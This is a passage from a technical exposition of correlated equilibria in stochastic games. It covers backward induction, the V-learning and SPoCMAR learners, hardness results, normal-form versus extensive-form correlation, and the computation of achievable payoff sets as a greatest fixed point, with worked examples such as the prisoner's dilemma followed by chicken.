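In each state, w(s) is the controller's share of the payoff if the minimiser picks the most damaging action. The value of such a game is rational if the input is rational. The earlier example could have the irrational value (√17 − 3)/2 because both players' actions determined whether play continued.

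Zero-sum games on networks extend this class to many players. The players are the nodes of a network, each player's reward is the sum of the rewards from separate two-player games with neighbours, and the rewards of all the players always add up to zero. If one player also controls the transitions, every coarse correlated equilibrium collapses to a Nash equilibrium. The argument has three steps:

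1. Replace the mediator with players who randomise independently, keeping each player's own probabilities in every state. A player's best deviation earns the same as before, because its rewards come from separate pairs and the controller's probabilities are unchanged.
2. No player's best deviation earned more than that player's equilibrium payoff under the mediator. Those payoffs added up to zero, so the best-deviation payoffs add up to at most zero.
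3. The payoffs from independent play also add up to zero, and none of them exceeds the corresponding best-deviation payoff. Each must therefore equal it, so no player can gain by deviating.

Kalogiannis and Panageas used this kind of collapse in 2023 to compute Nash equilibria in these games, but these equilibria are time-dependent. They first compute a time-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easy, and then keep only each player's own probabilities.

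Farina and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Anagnostides, Panageas, Farina and Sandholm on stationary equilibria in single-controller games whose coarse correlated equilibria collapse in this way. If every player repeatedly adjusts their stationary strategy in the direction that raises their own payoff, with a correction that anticipates the next adjustment, play converges efficiently to a stationary Nash equilibrium. Collapse therefore makes coarse correlated equilibria as hard to find as Nash equilibria in turn-taking games, but makes both easy to find in single-controller games.

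## Finding one correlated equilibrium: recommendations given step by step or all at once

If the mediator's rule may depend on the step number as well as the state, the loops that make stationary correlated equilibria hard to find no longer matter. An algorithm can work backwards from the last step, solving one linear program for each state and step.

### Backward induction

Take a game that stops after T steps, with m players who have at most A actions each. Let Vᵢ(t, s) be what player i expects from state s at step t onwards. The algorithm runs as follows:

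1. Set Vᵢ(T + 1, s) = 0 for every player i and state s.
2. For t = T, T − 1, …, 1 and every state s, form the one-shot game in which the joint action a pays player i the amount gᵢ(a) = rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(t + 1, s′).
3. Find a correlated equilibrium x of that one-shot game with a linear program. Store x as the mediator's rule for state s at step t, and set Vᵢ(t, s) = Σ x(a) gᵢ(a).

Daskalakis and colleagues call this procedure folklore. It resembles Shapley's value iteration, but uses a correlated equilibrium where Shapley uses the value of a zero-sum matrix game.

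No player can gain by disobeying the resulting rule, even with a strategy that uses the whole history. The mediator makes a fresh draw at each step, so a player learns nothing about later recommendations from earlier ones. Suppose no deviation can earn player i more than Vᵢ(t + 1, s′) from any state s′ at step t + 1. If player i replaces the recommendation aᵢ with φ(aᵢ) at step t, they get at most the expected value of gᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ), which the linear program's obedience constraints keep at or below Vᵢ(t, s). Repeating this argument back to the first step shows that the rule is an equilibrium from every state at every step.

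With S states and T steps, the algorithm solves S · T linear programs. For m players with at most A actions each, every program has at most Aᵐ unknowns, one per joint action, and at most mA(A − 1) obedience constraints. Two players with three actions each, 100 states and 50 steps need 5,000 programs with 9 unknowns and 12 obedience constraints each. The number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of players, but the payoff tables grow just as fast, so the running time is polynomial in the input size. Exact fractions could become very long because each program uses the results of earlier ones. Rounding each value by at most δ prevents this and lets a player gain at most 2Tδ by deviating.

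For a discounted game, the algorithm multiplies Vᵢ(t + 1, s′) by γ and stops after T steps, and the players may do anything afterwards. In the rescaled total, the later steps have a combined weight of

(1 − γ)(γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …) = γᵀ.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a player who deviates can gain at most 2γᵀ from the steps cut off. For γ = 0.99, this is below 0.01 when T = 528. The truncated rule is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the infinite game. However, truncation can eliminate equilibria that depend on the game having no last step, such as cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

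### What a rule without memory misses

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma once and then chicken once, with the same payoffs as before and no discounting. Backward induction starts with chicken. If it finds the correlated equilibrium that gives each player 5.25, it adds 5.25 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding the same number everywhere leaves the incentives unchanged, so both players defect and get a total of 6.25 each. Using another equilibrium of chicken would change the amounts added, but both players would still defect.

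A mediator who remembers the first step can do better. If exactly one player defects, the mediator tells the defector to yield in chicken and the other player to dare, which is an equilibrium where the defector gets 2. Otherwise, the mediator uses the equilibrium that gives each player 5.25. The total payoffs then depend on the first step as follows.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8.25, 8.25 | 7, 7 |
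| Defect | 7, 7 | 6.25, 6.25 |

Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 immediately but loses 3.25 in chicken. Cooperating is now better even if the other player defects, because the victim then gets 7 in chicken. The threat is credible because neither player could gain by refusing to carry it out. But it works only because chicken has several equilibria. If the second game were another prisoner's dilemma, its only correlated equilibrium would be mutual defection, so the mediator could not reward or punish anyone.

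Backward induction misses this equilibrium because it keeps only one payoff vector for each state and step. Recording the first step's outcome in the state would make the threat possible, but the algorithm solves chicken before the prisoner's dilemma, so it would select the equilibria the threat needs only by chance. In a longer game, recording the whole history would also make the number of states grow exponentially.

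### Learning the game by playing it

Backward induction needs to know every reward and transition probability. Players who don't know them can learn by playing the game many times, and researchers call each play an episode. In the algorithm that Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *V-Learning*, each player uses only the states and their own actions and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each state s and step t, a player keeps

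- an estimate V(t, s) of their own future payoff, which starts at the maximum of T + 1 − t;
- the number n of visits so far;
- a probability distribution over their own actions.

On the nth visit, the player draws an action from this distribution, receives a reward r, sees the next state s′ and changes the estimate to

(1 − αₙ) V(t, s) + αₙ ( r + V(t + 1, s′) + βₙ ), with αₙ = (T + 1)/(T + n),

capped at T + 1 − t. The bonus βₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It keeps the estimates optimistic for rarely visited states, which encourages the players to explore them. The weights αₙ favour recent visits, because early ones relied on poor estimates for the next step. In a game of ten steps, the hundredth visit has a weight of 0.1, while a plain average would give it 0.01.

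The player then passes r + V(t + 1, s′) to a bandit algorithm, a no-regret method that needs only the payoff of the action taken. The algorithm adjusts the distribution for that state and step. No player stores a table of joint actions.

After K episodes, the players turn their records into a correlated rule. They share a random seed, which they use to make the same random choices:

1. Pick one of the K episodes at random.
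2. In the current state and step, look up all the visits before that episode, and pick one of them at random, with weights that depend on αₙ.
3. Play the distribution used on that visit.
4. Move to the episode of that visit, and return to step 2 for the next step of the game.

The players have to go back to the earlier episode because the estimate from that visit depended on how they were then behaving at later steps. The episode they reach depends on the states they have passed through, so the rule is history-dependent. Storing the rule takes space proportional to the sum of the players' numbers of actions, rather than their product, though the space also grows with K.

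Jin and colleagues prove that about T⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. A correlated equilibrium takes about T⁵SA²/ε², and the bandit algorithm must also ensure that a player would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Both bounds depend on the number of players only through logarithms. The best earlier algorithm needed about T⁴S²Aᵐ/ε² episodes. With ten players, ten actions each, ten steps, 20 states and ε = 1 (a tenth of the maximum total reward), the bound for coarse correlated equilibria falls from 4 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁷.

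Daskalakis and colleagues designed a learner, SPoCMAR, whose output is a time-dependent rule. Like backward induction, it finishes the later steps before it starts on the earlier ones. It works in stages, each of which goes from the last step to the first:

1. At step t, every player starts a new bandit algorithm in each state.
2. The players reach step t using rules from earlier stages that are known to visit particular states, as well as purely random play. At step t they follow their bandit algorithms, which count the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
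3. The new rule for each state copies the frequencies of the joint actions that the players actually used there, and the average payoff becomes the state's estimated value.

The algorithm assigns the highest possible value to states that the players have rarely reached at a given step. At the end of a stage, the players test how often the new rule visits each state at each step. If it often reaches a combination of state and step that was rarely reached before, they save the rule for exploring that combination and begin another stage. Otherwise they stop. Each stage except the last adds at least one such combination, so there are at most ST + 1 stages.

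SPoCMAR finds a coarse correlated equilibrium after about T¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes. In the example with ten players, that is 8 × 10¹⁴ episodes, far more than V-learning's bound but less than the earlier algorithm's. The guarantee covers only deviations from the start of the game.

### Why the players need a shared seed

In one-shot games, the average play of independent no-regret algorithms approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium without a mediator or seed. One might hope V-learning's independent phase does the same in stochastic games.

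Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that no efficient algorithm can. Let σ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the players' strategies in episode k. Player i's regret after K episodes is

max over σᵢ of Σ [ Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) − Vᵢ(σ⁽ᵏ⁾) ],

where the sum runs over the episodes. If nobody's regret exceeds εK, then picking an episode at random and repeating its strategies is a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε, and the converse also holds.

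Low regret is a demanding condition because the strategy σᵢ may depend on history. Suppose a game has ten steps, and player 1 gets 1 at each step for matching player 2's choice of left or right. Player 2 picks left at every step in half of the episodes and right at every step in the other half. No strategy that depends only on the step number gets more than 5 on average, but copying player 2's previous move gets an average of 9.5.

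Foster and colleagues use this kind of inference to reduce finding a Nash equilibrium to keeping regret low. They build a stochastic game by repeating a one-shot game for many steps. Suppose that a mixture of K strategy profiles, in each of which the players randomise independently, is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the stochastic game. A player could treat the K profiles as competing forecasts of the opponent's moves and give more weight to those that have predicted well. After roughly log(K)/ε² steps, the weighted forecast is on average nearly as good as knowing which profile the mixture selected. Since a best reply to this forecast can't gain the player much, the players must usually be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game already. An algorithm that has the K profiles can simulate this process and extract that equilibrium.

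If PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a sequence of independent, time-dependent strategies with low regret for both players in a two-player game. This is true even if a central computer knows the game and chooses both players' strategies. If PPAD-ETH holds, there is some constant error that even algorithms taking somewhat longer than polynomial time cannot achieve.

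History-dependent strategies would allow threats, which could sustain play far from any one-shot equilibrium. Foster and colleagues prove hardness for these strategies with three players, using ideas from the kibitzer construction of Borgs and colleagues. They also show that if the players don't know the game, the number of episodes must grow exponentially with the number of players, even with unlimited computing power.

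The theorem shows hardness only for coarse correlated equilibria that mix a small number of independent strategy profiles. Without that restriction, backward induction finds one. V-learning's final rule avoids the restriction because it uses the seed to pick a new visit at every step, so it can combine the recorded strategies in exponentially many ways. Foster and colleagues also cite a 2022 algorithm with low regret against all time-dependent deviations, so the difficulty comes from deviations that depend on earlier play.

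### Revealing the whole plan at the start

So far, players have heard each recommendation only when they needed it. There are two standard versions of correlated equilibrium for games with several steps, which differ in this timing:

- In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), the mediator reveals each recommendation when play reaches the point where it applies. A player deciding whether to obey doesn't yet know any later recommendations.
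- In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), the mediator draws a complete plan for each player before the game and shows each player their own plan, including recommendations for states that play may never reach.

The NFCE condition is

E[ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) | πᵢ ] ≤ E[ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | πᵢ ]

for every plan πᵢ that player i might receive and every strategy πᵢ′. The EFCE is due to von Stengel and Forges (2008), who defined it in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* for game trees. Every NFCE becomes an EFCE if the mediator holds back the later recommendations, because players with less information have fewer ways to deviate.

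*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the converse fails. Player 1 can end the game and take 5/4, or enter a second step in which each player chooses a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, they get (2, 1), and if both choose Stravinsky, they get (1, 2). If they choose differently, both get 0. A mediator can toss a fair coin at the second step to pick a concert and recommend it to both players. Player 1 then expects 3/2 from entering, so this is an EFCE.

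It isn't an NFCE, because if player 1 is given the plan "enter, then Stravinsky", they know that entering will give them only 1, so they take the 5/4 instead. For the same reason, no NFCE can lead to the Stravinsky concert, so player 2 can get at most 1 after entry. In an EFCE, the mediator can choose Stravinsky with probability 3/4, which gives player 1 an average of exactly 5/4 and player 2 an average of 7/4.

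Telling players their full plans in advance also makes the threats less effective in the prisoner's dilemma followed by chicken. Let γ be the discount factor for the second step. If the mediator waits until that step to recommend actions for it, cooperation requires 3 + 5.25γ ≥ 5 + 2γ, so γ ≥ 8/13, about 0.62. If players see their plans in advance, a player told to yield after mutual cooperation expects only 14/3 from chicken. That player cooperates only if 3 + (14/3)γ ≥ 5 + 2γ, so γ ≥ 0.75. When γ is between 8/13 and 0.75, the same rule is an EFCE but not an NFCE.

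Anagnostides and colleagues argue that NFCE is the right notion when a mediator gives players complete instructions and then withdraws. Their example is a traffic coordinator that sends autonomous vehicles their full routes before departure, so each vehicle can inspect its route before deciding whether to follow it.

### Backward induction for complete plans

Ordinary backward induction fails for NFCEs because it summarises a later state by an average payoff, while a player who has seen the plan knows whether their payoff there will be above or below that average. Anagnostides and colleagues solve this problem by choosing equilibria in which players can't learn this from the plan. In a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game, a player expects the same payoff from obeying whichever action the mediator recommends. If two players get 1 each for matching and 0 otherwise,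 using a shared coin toss to choose which action both play satisfies this condition. If one of the matching outcomes pays only 1/2, the coin toss is still a correlated equilibrium, but each player can now tell from the recommendation whether to expect 1 or 1/2.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition too, because all the actions that a player mixes must earn the same. A constant-expectation equilibrium therefore always exists. To find one approximately, the algorithm tries out a payoff ℓᵢ for each player from a grid of spacing η. For each combination of payoffs, it checks whether a linear program has a solution. The program has the usual obedience constraints and also requires

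ℓᵢ · p(aᵢ) ≤ w(aᵢ) ≤ (ℓᵢ + η) · p(aᵢ)

for every player i and action aᵢ. Here p(aᵢ) is the probability that the mediator recommends aᵢ to player i, and w(aᵢ) is the sum of player i's payoffs over the joint actions that contain aᵢ, weighted by their probabilities.

With total payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the full algorithm sets η = ε/T and runs backward induction with these equilibria, using ℓᵢ as the value of each state. Before the game, the mediator draws the recommendations independently for each state and step and gives every player their complete plan. Player i learns something from the plan about what the others will do in each state, but seeing their action in one state adds no information about their actions in another, so the player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In each state, the recommended action is worth at least ℓᵢ and no other action is worth more than ℓᵢ + η,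 so a player who deviates gains at most η per step and Tη = ε in total.

The running time is S(AT/ε)^O(m), times a factor polynomial in the number of digits in the input. For any fixed number of players, this is polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, while the best earlier algorithms took time exponential in 1/ε. But the number of grid combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, each player has 101 possible values of ℓᵢ, so the algorithm may have to try 10,201 combinations per state and step for two players and about ten billion for five.

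The algorithm may also find only poor equilibria. In chicken, a driver who hears "dare" expects at least 14/3 in any correlated equilibrium, while one who hears "yield" expects at most 14/3. If both recommendations are possible, a constant expectation means that both payoffs are 14/3, which happens only if the other driver yields with probability 2/3 in either case. The drivers' choices are then independent, so every constant-expectation equilibrium of chicken is a Nash equilibrium, and the mediator can no longer give both drivers 5.25.

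Anagnostides and colleagues prove that an algorithm can't avoid constant-expectation equilibria if it draws the recommendations for different states independently. They take any one-shot game with m players and add a tester and a preliminary step, in which one of the m players, picked at random, plays matching pennies against the tester. The player gets 2 if the pennies match, and otherwise the tester gets 2. If the player chose heads, the m players then play the original game. Otherwise, play ends.

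Suppose the player expects an average of 1/2 from the original game. In equilibrium, the tester then plays heads with probability 3/8, so that heads and tails are both worth 5/4 to the player. But if the player learns from the plan that the original game will pay them 1, heads is worth 7/4, and if they learn that it will pay 0, heads is worth only 3/4. Either way, the player can gain by changing the first move. The mediator can prevent this only if the player's expected payoff in the original game is the same for every recommendation.

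Constant-expectation equilibria are themselves hard to find in two situations, so NFCEs with independent recommendations are too. Both hardness results hold even with two steps:

- With many players who have two actions each at every state, and a short description of the game, the problem is PPAD-hard for an error proportional to 1/m.
- With three players and a fixed number of states, it is PPAD-hard if the error must be exponentially small.

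The first result makes a polynomial-time algorithm for many players unlikely, and the second makes it unlikely that the dependence on 1/ε can improve to log(1/ε). It remains open whether a mediator could avoid these difficulties by correlating recommendations across states.

### Game trees with private information

The standard model of games with private information, such as poker, is a game tree that groups nodes the acting player can't tell apart into information sets. Backward induction doesn't work on such games, because a player's best action depends on what the others are likely to know, which depends on how they played earlier. An algorithm therefore can't solve the later parts of the game separately from the earlier ones.

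Huang and von Stengel nevertheless showed in *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (2008) how to find an EFCE in time polynomial in the size of the tree, by extending the method of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden. A linear program for the mediator's rule would need an unknown for every combination of plans, too many to write down. Its dual, a companion program, has far fewer unknowns, one for each obedience constraint. For any proposed solution to the dual, the algorithm quickly finds a profile of independent strategies that rules it out. After polynomially many such profiles, some mixture of them is an EFCE.

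This does not conflict with the theorem of Foster and colleagues on small mixtures, because their games have short descriptions as graphs but exponentially large trees.

*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether such a game has an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given threshold. The table shows the complexity of this problem and of finding any one equilibrium, for trees with chance moves and any number of players. In a coarse NFCE, players must decide whether to deviate before they see their recommended plans.

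| Equilibrium | Finding one | Deciding whether a good one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | FIXP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| NFCE | open, but no harder than Nash | PSPACE-hard |
| EFCE | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Coarse NFCE | polynomial time | NP-complete |

The class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE, contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium in one-shot games, but in game trees the best normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) is harder to find than the best Nash equilibrium, unless ∃ℝ equals PSPACE.

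The difference between EFCE and NFCE comes partly from the length of the description an optimal equilibrium needs. Cheval and colleagues give a short description of an optimal EFCE that a computer can check in polynomial time, so the threshold problem is in NP. For NFCEs, they construct a tree of polynomial size in which every optimal equilibrium mixes exponentially many combinations of plans. This suggests that optimal NFCEs have no short description in general, but it doesn't rule out a short encoding.

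For EFCEs in two-player trees, how hard the threshold problem is depends on whether players can have private information about chance moves. Von Stengel and Forges described the set of all EFCEs in polynomial size for two-player games without chance moves, which makes the best one easy to find. Cheval and colleagues cite a later polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games in which both players see every chance move. If a player can have private information about a chance move, such as a hand of cards, the problem is NP-hard.

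The PSPACE-hardness theorem also concerns trees that allow private information, and its proof uses chance moves and an unlimited number of players. Cheval and colleagues originally claimed the same result without chance moves, but withdrew it after finding that part of the construction was insufficient. The theorem does not establish how hard it is to find the best NFCE when everyone sees the state.

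The temptation to leave before the Stravinsky concert, the tester's game and the barrier to no-regret learning all arise even when every player sees every state. Visible states do help, however, in finding a single NFCE. The algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues depends on them, and it is still unknown whether any algorithm can find an NFCE of a two-player game tree with private information in time polynomial in the size of the tree and 1/ε.

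## The set of all achievable payoffs as a fixed point

Backward induction keeps only one payoff vector for each state and step, so it misses equilibria that depend on threats. In the prisoner's dilemma followed by chicken, the mediator needs chicken to be worth 5.25 to each player if both cooperated, but only 2 to a player who defected alone. If play may depend on history, an algorithm has to compute all the payoffs achievable from each state.

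From here on, the mediator reveals recommendations step by step. After any history, no player may gain by disobeying, so every threat must be credible. Payoffs are discounted sums without the factor 1 − γ.

### Why one value per state is not enough

Most versions of value iteration for general games store action values, the payoff a player expects from a joint action now and the current plan afterwards:

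Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′).

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) that working out a strategy from action values can fail even if those values are exactly right.

In the only stationary equilibrium of the game of keeping and sending with γ = 3/4, player 2 sends with probability 5/12, and state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1. Suppose we raise player 1's reward for sending from 0 to 1/4, and player 1's reward when player 2 keeps from 3 to 13/4. In the new equilibrium, player 2 sends with probability 1/2, and state 2 is worth only 5 to player 1. But every action value stays the same. For example, sending was worth 0 + ¾ · 16/3 = 4 to player 1 and is now worth 1/4 + ¾ · 5 = 4. An algorithm that uses only the action values gets the same input from both games, so it can't find the right strategy for both.

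Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every two-player, two-state game of this kind has such a counterpart. The theorem concerns action values and stationary equilibria, and they note that storing state values as well might avoid the problem. (In this pair of games, the state values do differ.)

Value iteration is more useful if strategies may change over time. In many games, its strategies never converge but repeat in a cycle, and playing that cycle in reverse order forms an equilibrium. In tests on random turn-taking games, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 strategies in 99.99% of cases. In a cyclic equilibrium, a state has a different value at each point of the cycle. However, the cycle continues whatever the players do, so they cannot use it to punish one another.

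### Achievable sets

The alternative is to store a set of payoff vectors for each state. The achievable set A(s) contains every payoff vector that the players can get in some equilibrium starting in s. In a one-shot game, this is the set of correlated equilibrium payoffs, which is a quadrilateral for chicken.

*Solving Stochastic Games* (Mac Dermed and Isbell) gives a small example called the Breakup Game. Two players take turns either passing, which gives both a payoff of 0, or exiting, which ends the game. The payoffs are (1, −2) if player 1 exits and (2, −1) if player 2 exits, and the discount factor is 0.9. Player 1 most wants player 2 to exit, but would rather exit than have both players pass forever. Player 2 most wants both players to pass forever, but would rather exit than have player 1 exit on the next turn.

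In the only stationary equilibrium, each player exits with probability 19/99, about 0.19, on every turn. Starting from player 1's turn, the payoffs are about (1, −1.11). With history-dependent rules, the achievable sets are two triangles:

- on player 1's turn, the corners are (1, −0.5), (1, −2) and (1.8, −0.9);
- on player 2's turn, the corners are (0.9, −0.45), (0.9, −1) and (2, −1).

The point (1.8, −0.9) is better for both players than the stationary equilibrium. Player 1 passes and player 2 exits immediately, because if player 2 passed, the mediator would tell player 1 to exit, and player 2 would get 0.9 · (−2) = −1.8 instead of −1.

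### Deriving the update

Suppose we know the achievable set of every possible next state. An equilibrium that starts in s specifies a distribution x(a) over joint actions for the current step and a continuation for each possible outcome of that step. Since players care only about payoffs, we can replace each continuation with the payoff vector it gives them. Let w(a, b; s′) be the vector that the mediator promises if it recommends a, the players play b, and the next state is s′. Let a[i→d] be the joint action a with player i's action changed to d.

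A vector v is achievable in s if and only if some x and w satisfy three constraints.

The Bellman constraint makes v the sum of the current rewards and the discounted promises:

v = Σ x(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(a, a; s′) ].

The incentive constraint makes obedience worthwhile. For every player i, recommendation c and alternative action d,

Σ x(a) [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) wᵢ(a, a; s′) ] ≥ Σ x(a) [ rᵢ(s, a[i→d]) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a[i→d]) wᵢ(a, a[i→d]; s′) ],

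where the outer sums run over the joint actions a in which player i's part is c.

The continuation constraint says that the mediator can only promise what some equilibrium delivers:

w(a, b; s′) ∈ A(s′) for all a, b and s′.

An achievable vector v meets these constraints because, in any equilibrium that gives v, the play after the first step is itself an equilibrium, so its payoffs lie in the achievable set of the next state. Conversely, if x and w meet the constraints, the mediator can achieve v by drawing the first recommendation from x and then switching to an equilibrium that gives the promised vector. The incentive constraint covers only one act of disobedience. This is enough because play continues with an equilibrium after a deviation, so the deviator can't gain by disobeying again.

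The constraints define an update Φ that turns one collection of sets into another. Given a set W(s) for every state s, let Φ(W)(s) be the set of all v that satisfy the constraints in s when W replaces A in the continuation constraint. The achievable sets satisfy A = Φ(A), so they are a fixed point of Φ.

The Breakup Game's triangles meet this condition. On player 1's turn, passing multiplies the triangle for player 2's turn by 0.9, which gives the corners (0.81, −0.405), (0.81, −0.9) and (1.8, −0.9). Player 1 can get 1 by exiting, so the incentive constraint removes every point that gives player 1 less than 1. The remaining piece has corners (1, −0.5), (1, −0.9) and (1.8, −0.9). The mediator can also tell player 1 to exit, which gives (1, −2), or choose at random between the two recommendations, which gives averages of their payoffs. Together, these payoffs form the triangle for player 1's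 turn. A similar calculation gives the triangle for player 2's turn.

The update also determines how severe a credible threat can be. The worst payoff the mediator can promise player i in state s′ is the lowest payoff for i in A(s′). This may be higher than the punishment value pᵢ(s′), because the harshest punishment might also hurt the punishers. In *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues instead compute the punishment values in advance and use them as threats. This can make the sets larger, but some of the threats may not be credible.

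### From repeated games to stochastic games

The method comes from an economics paper, *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990), which studies repeated games in which players see only an imperfect signal of each other's actions. The paper analyses the set of equilibrium payoffs directly instead of listing strategies. Its central idea is self-generation. In our notation, a bounded collection of sets W is self-generating if W(s) ⊆ Φ(W)(s) for every state s, so that promises from W are enough to support every payoff vector in W. Every vector in these sets is an equilibrium payoff, so we can prove that a payoff is achievable by finding a self-generating collection that contains it, without knowing the full achievable sets.

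Abreu and colleagues had a single set to analyse, because a repeated game has only one state. Murray and Gordon, in *Multi-Robot Negotiation*, extended the approach to stochastic games, with one set per state. Their players choose a joint action by a public random draw, so everyone knows what the others are about to do. The incentive constraint then applies to each joint action separately. A joint action a with promises w survives if, for every player i,

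rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) wᵢ(s′) ≥ max over d of [ rᵢ(s, a[i→d]) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a[i→d]) uᵢ(s′) ].

Here uᵢ(s′) is player i's payoff in an equilibrium that the others use to punish i. The method starts with sets that are too large, discards the vectors that fail this test, takes all averages of the rest, and repeats. It needs the punishing equilibria as input and finds every payoff vector that those punishments can enforce.

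According to Mac Dermed and Isbell, a 2007 technical report by Murray and Gordon gave an exact method for computing correlated equilibria with credible threats and proved that the method converges, though possibly only after infinitely many iterations.

### The greatest fixed point

Shapley's update for zero-sum games is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the update converges to it from any starting guess. Gan and Majumdar show that Φ is not a contraction. It can have several fixed points, and for some starting sets the iteration may never converge. But Φ is monotone, meaning that if W′(s) ⊆ W(s) for every state s, then Φ(W′)(s) ⊆ Φ(W)(s) for every state s. This is because enlarging the sets only adds to the promises the mediator can choose from.

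By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, a monotone map of this kind has a greatest fixed point, which contains all the others. Gan and Majumdar prove that this greatest fixed point is the collection of achievable sets. Since A is a fixed point, they only have to show that A contains every other fixed point.

Suppose W is a bounded fixed point of Φ and v is any vector in W(s). Because W = Φ(W), some distribution and some promises from W support v. Each promise is also in W, so further promises from W support it in the same way, and so on forever. This gives the mediator a complete rule that satisfies the incentive constraint at every step. After k steps, the outstanding promises have a weight of only γᵏ in the total. Since the promises are bounded, their contribution shrinks to zero, and the total discounted reward equals v. So v is the payoff vector of an equilibrium, and W(s) lies inside A(s).

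To find the greatest fixed point, the iteration should start with a box B that contains every possible discounted total. The first update can only remove points from the box. By monotonicity, every later update also produces sets that lie inside the previous ones:

B ⊇ Φ(B) ⊇ Φ(Φ(B)) ⊇ …

No update removes an achievable vector, because if the current set B contains the achievable set A, then A = Φ(A) ⊆ Φ(B). Gan and Majumdar prove that the iteration eventually removes every vector outside A, so the intersection of the sets it produces is A.

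This last step needs proof because a shrinking sequence of sets can have an empty limit, as the open intervals (0, 1/k) do. Gan and Majumdar rule this out by proving that Φ maps non-empty, closed, convex sets to sets with the same properties. The sets stay convex because the mediator can choose at random between two rules that players have no reason to disobey.

After k rounds, the sets describe the payoffs the players could get if the mediator had to respect their incentives for k steps and could then promise anything in the box. As k grows, fewer unrealistic promises can affect the start of the game.

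### A game that continues only while both cooperate

Gan and Majumdar use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show why the starting point matters. The game has γ = 2/3 and ends as soon as anyone defects.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1, and the game continues | −1, 2, and the game ends |
| Defect | 2, −1, and the game ends | 0, 0, and the game ends |

If both players always cooperate, each gets 1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … = 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and nothing afterwards. Permanent cooperation is therefore an equilibrium with payoffs (3, 3). The players don't need to remember anything to punish a defection, because defecting ends the game.

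Now suppose the mediator recommends cooperation and promises each player a payoff of u if the game continues. Obeying is worth 1 + (2/3)u and defecting is worth 2, so a player will obey only if u ≥ 1.5.

If the iteration starts with the single vector (0, 0), the only possible promise is 0. Defecting then earns more whatever the other player does, so both players defect and the update returns (0, 0) again, which is a fixed point but not the greatest one.

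A starting box from −3 to 6 for each player contains every possible total. For each round, the table gives the highest payoff in the resulting sets that is the same for both players.

| Starting set | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole box | 6 | 5 | 4.33 | 3.89 | 3 |
| Only (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.56 | 3 |
| Only (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

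The vector (1.5, 1.5) is just enough to support cooperation. If the iteration starts with only (1.49, 1.49), cooperation fails and the first round returns only (0, 0). Two starting sets that differ by 0.01 in each payoff therefore lead to sets that differ by 2 after one round, so the map from one round's set to the next is not a contraction.

The box, by contrast, initially contains payoffs that nobody could deliver. Suppose the mediator promises both players 3.1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 now, so the next promise must be (3.1 − 1)/(2/3) = 3.15, and the one after that 3.225. The excess over 3 grows by half at every step until the promise leaves the box. Gan and Majumdar compare such overestimates to bubbles. The update removes them because each round checks the promises one step further ahead.

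In this game, the whole achievable set is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (2.5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 2.5). To reach (2.5, 1), the mediator tells player 2 to cooperate and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to tell player 1 to cooperate or defect. If the mediator tells both to cooperate and they obey, they cooperate from then on, which is worth 3 to each. Player 1 therefore expects ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5. Player 2 expects ½ · 3 − ½ · 1 = 1, and would also expect ½ · 2 = 1 from defecting, so player 2 has no reason to disobey.

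This example also shows why a promise must depend on the recommendation as well as on what the players did. Suppose the mediator tells player 1 to defect, but player 1 cooperates. If the mediator then allowed permanent cooperation, player 1 would get 3 instead of 2 and would always ignore the instruction to defect. The mediator must therefore punish disobedience by recommending mutual defection at the next step, so that disobeying is worth only 1. The same joint action earns a promise of (3, 3) when player 1 was told to cooperate.

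### Why a finite horizon loses the equilibrium

Cutting off a discounted game after many steps works for one-player and zero-sum games, because later rewards have little weight. In the game above, however, it eliminates cooperation no matter how late the cut-off is.

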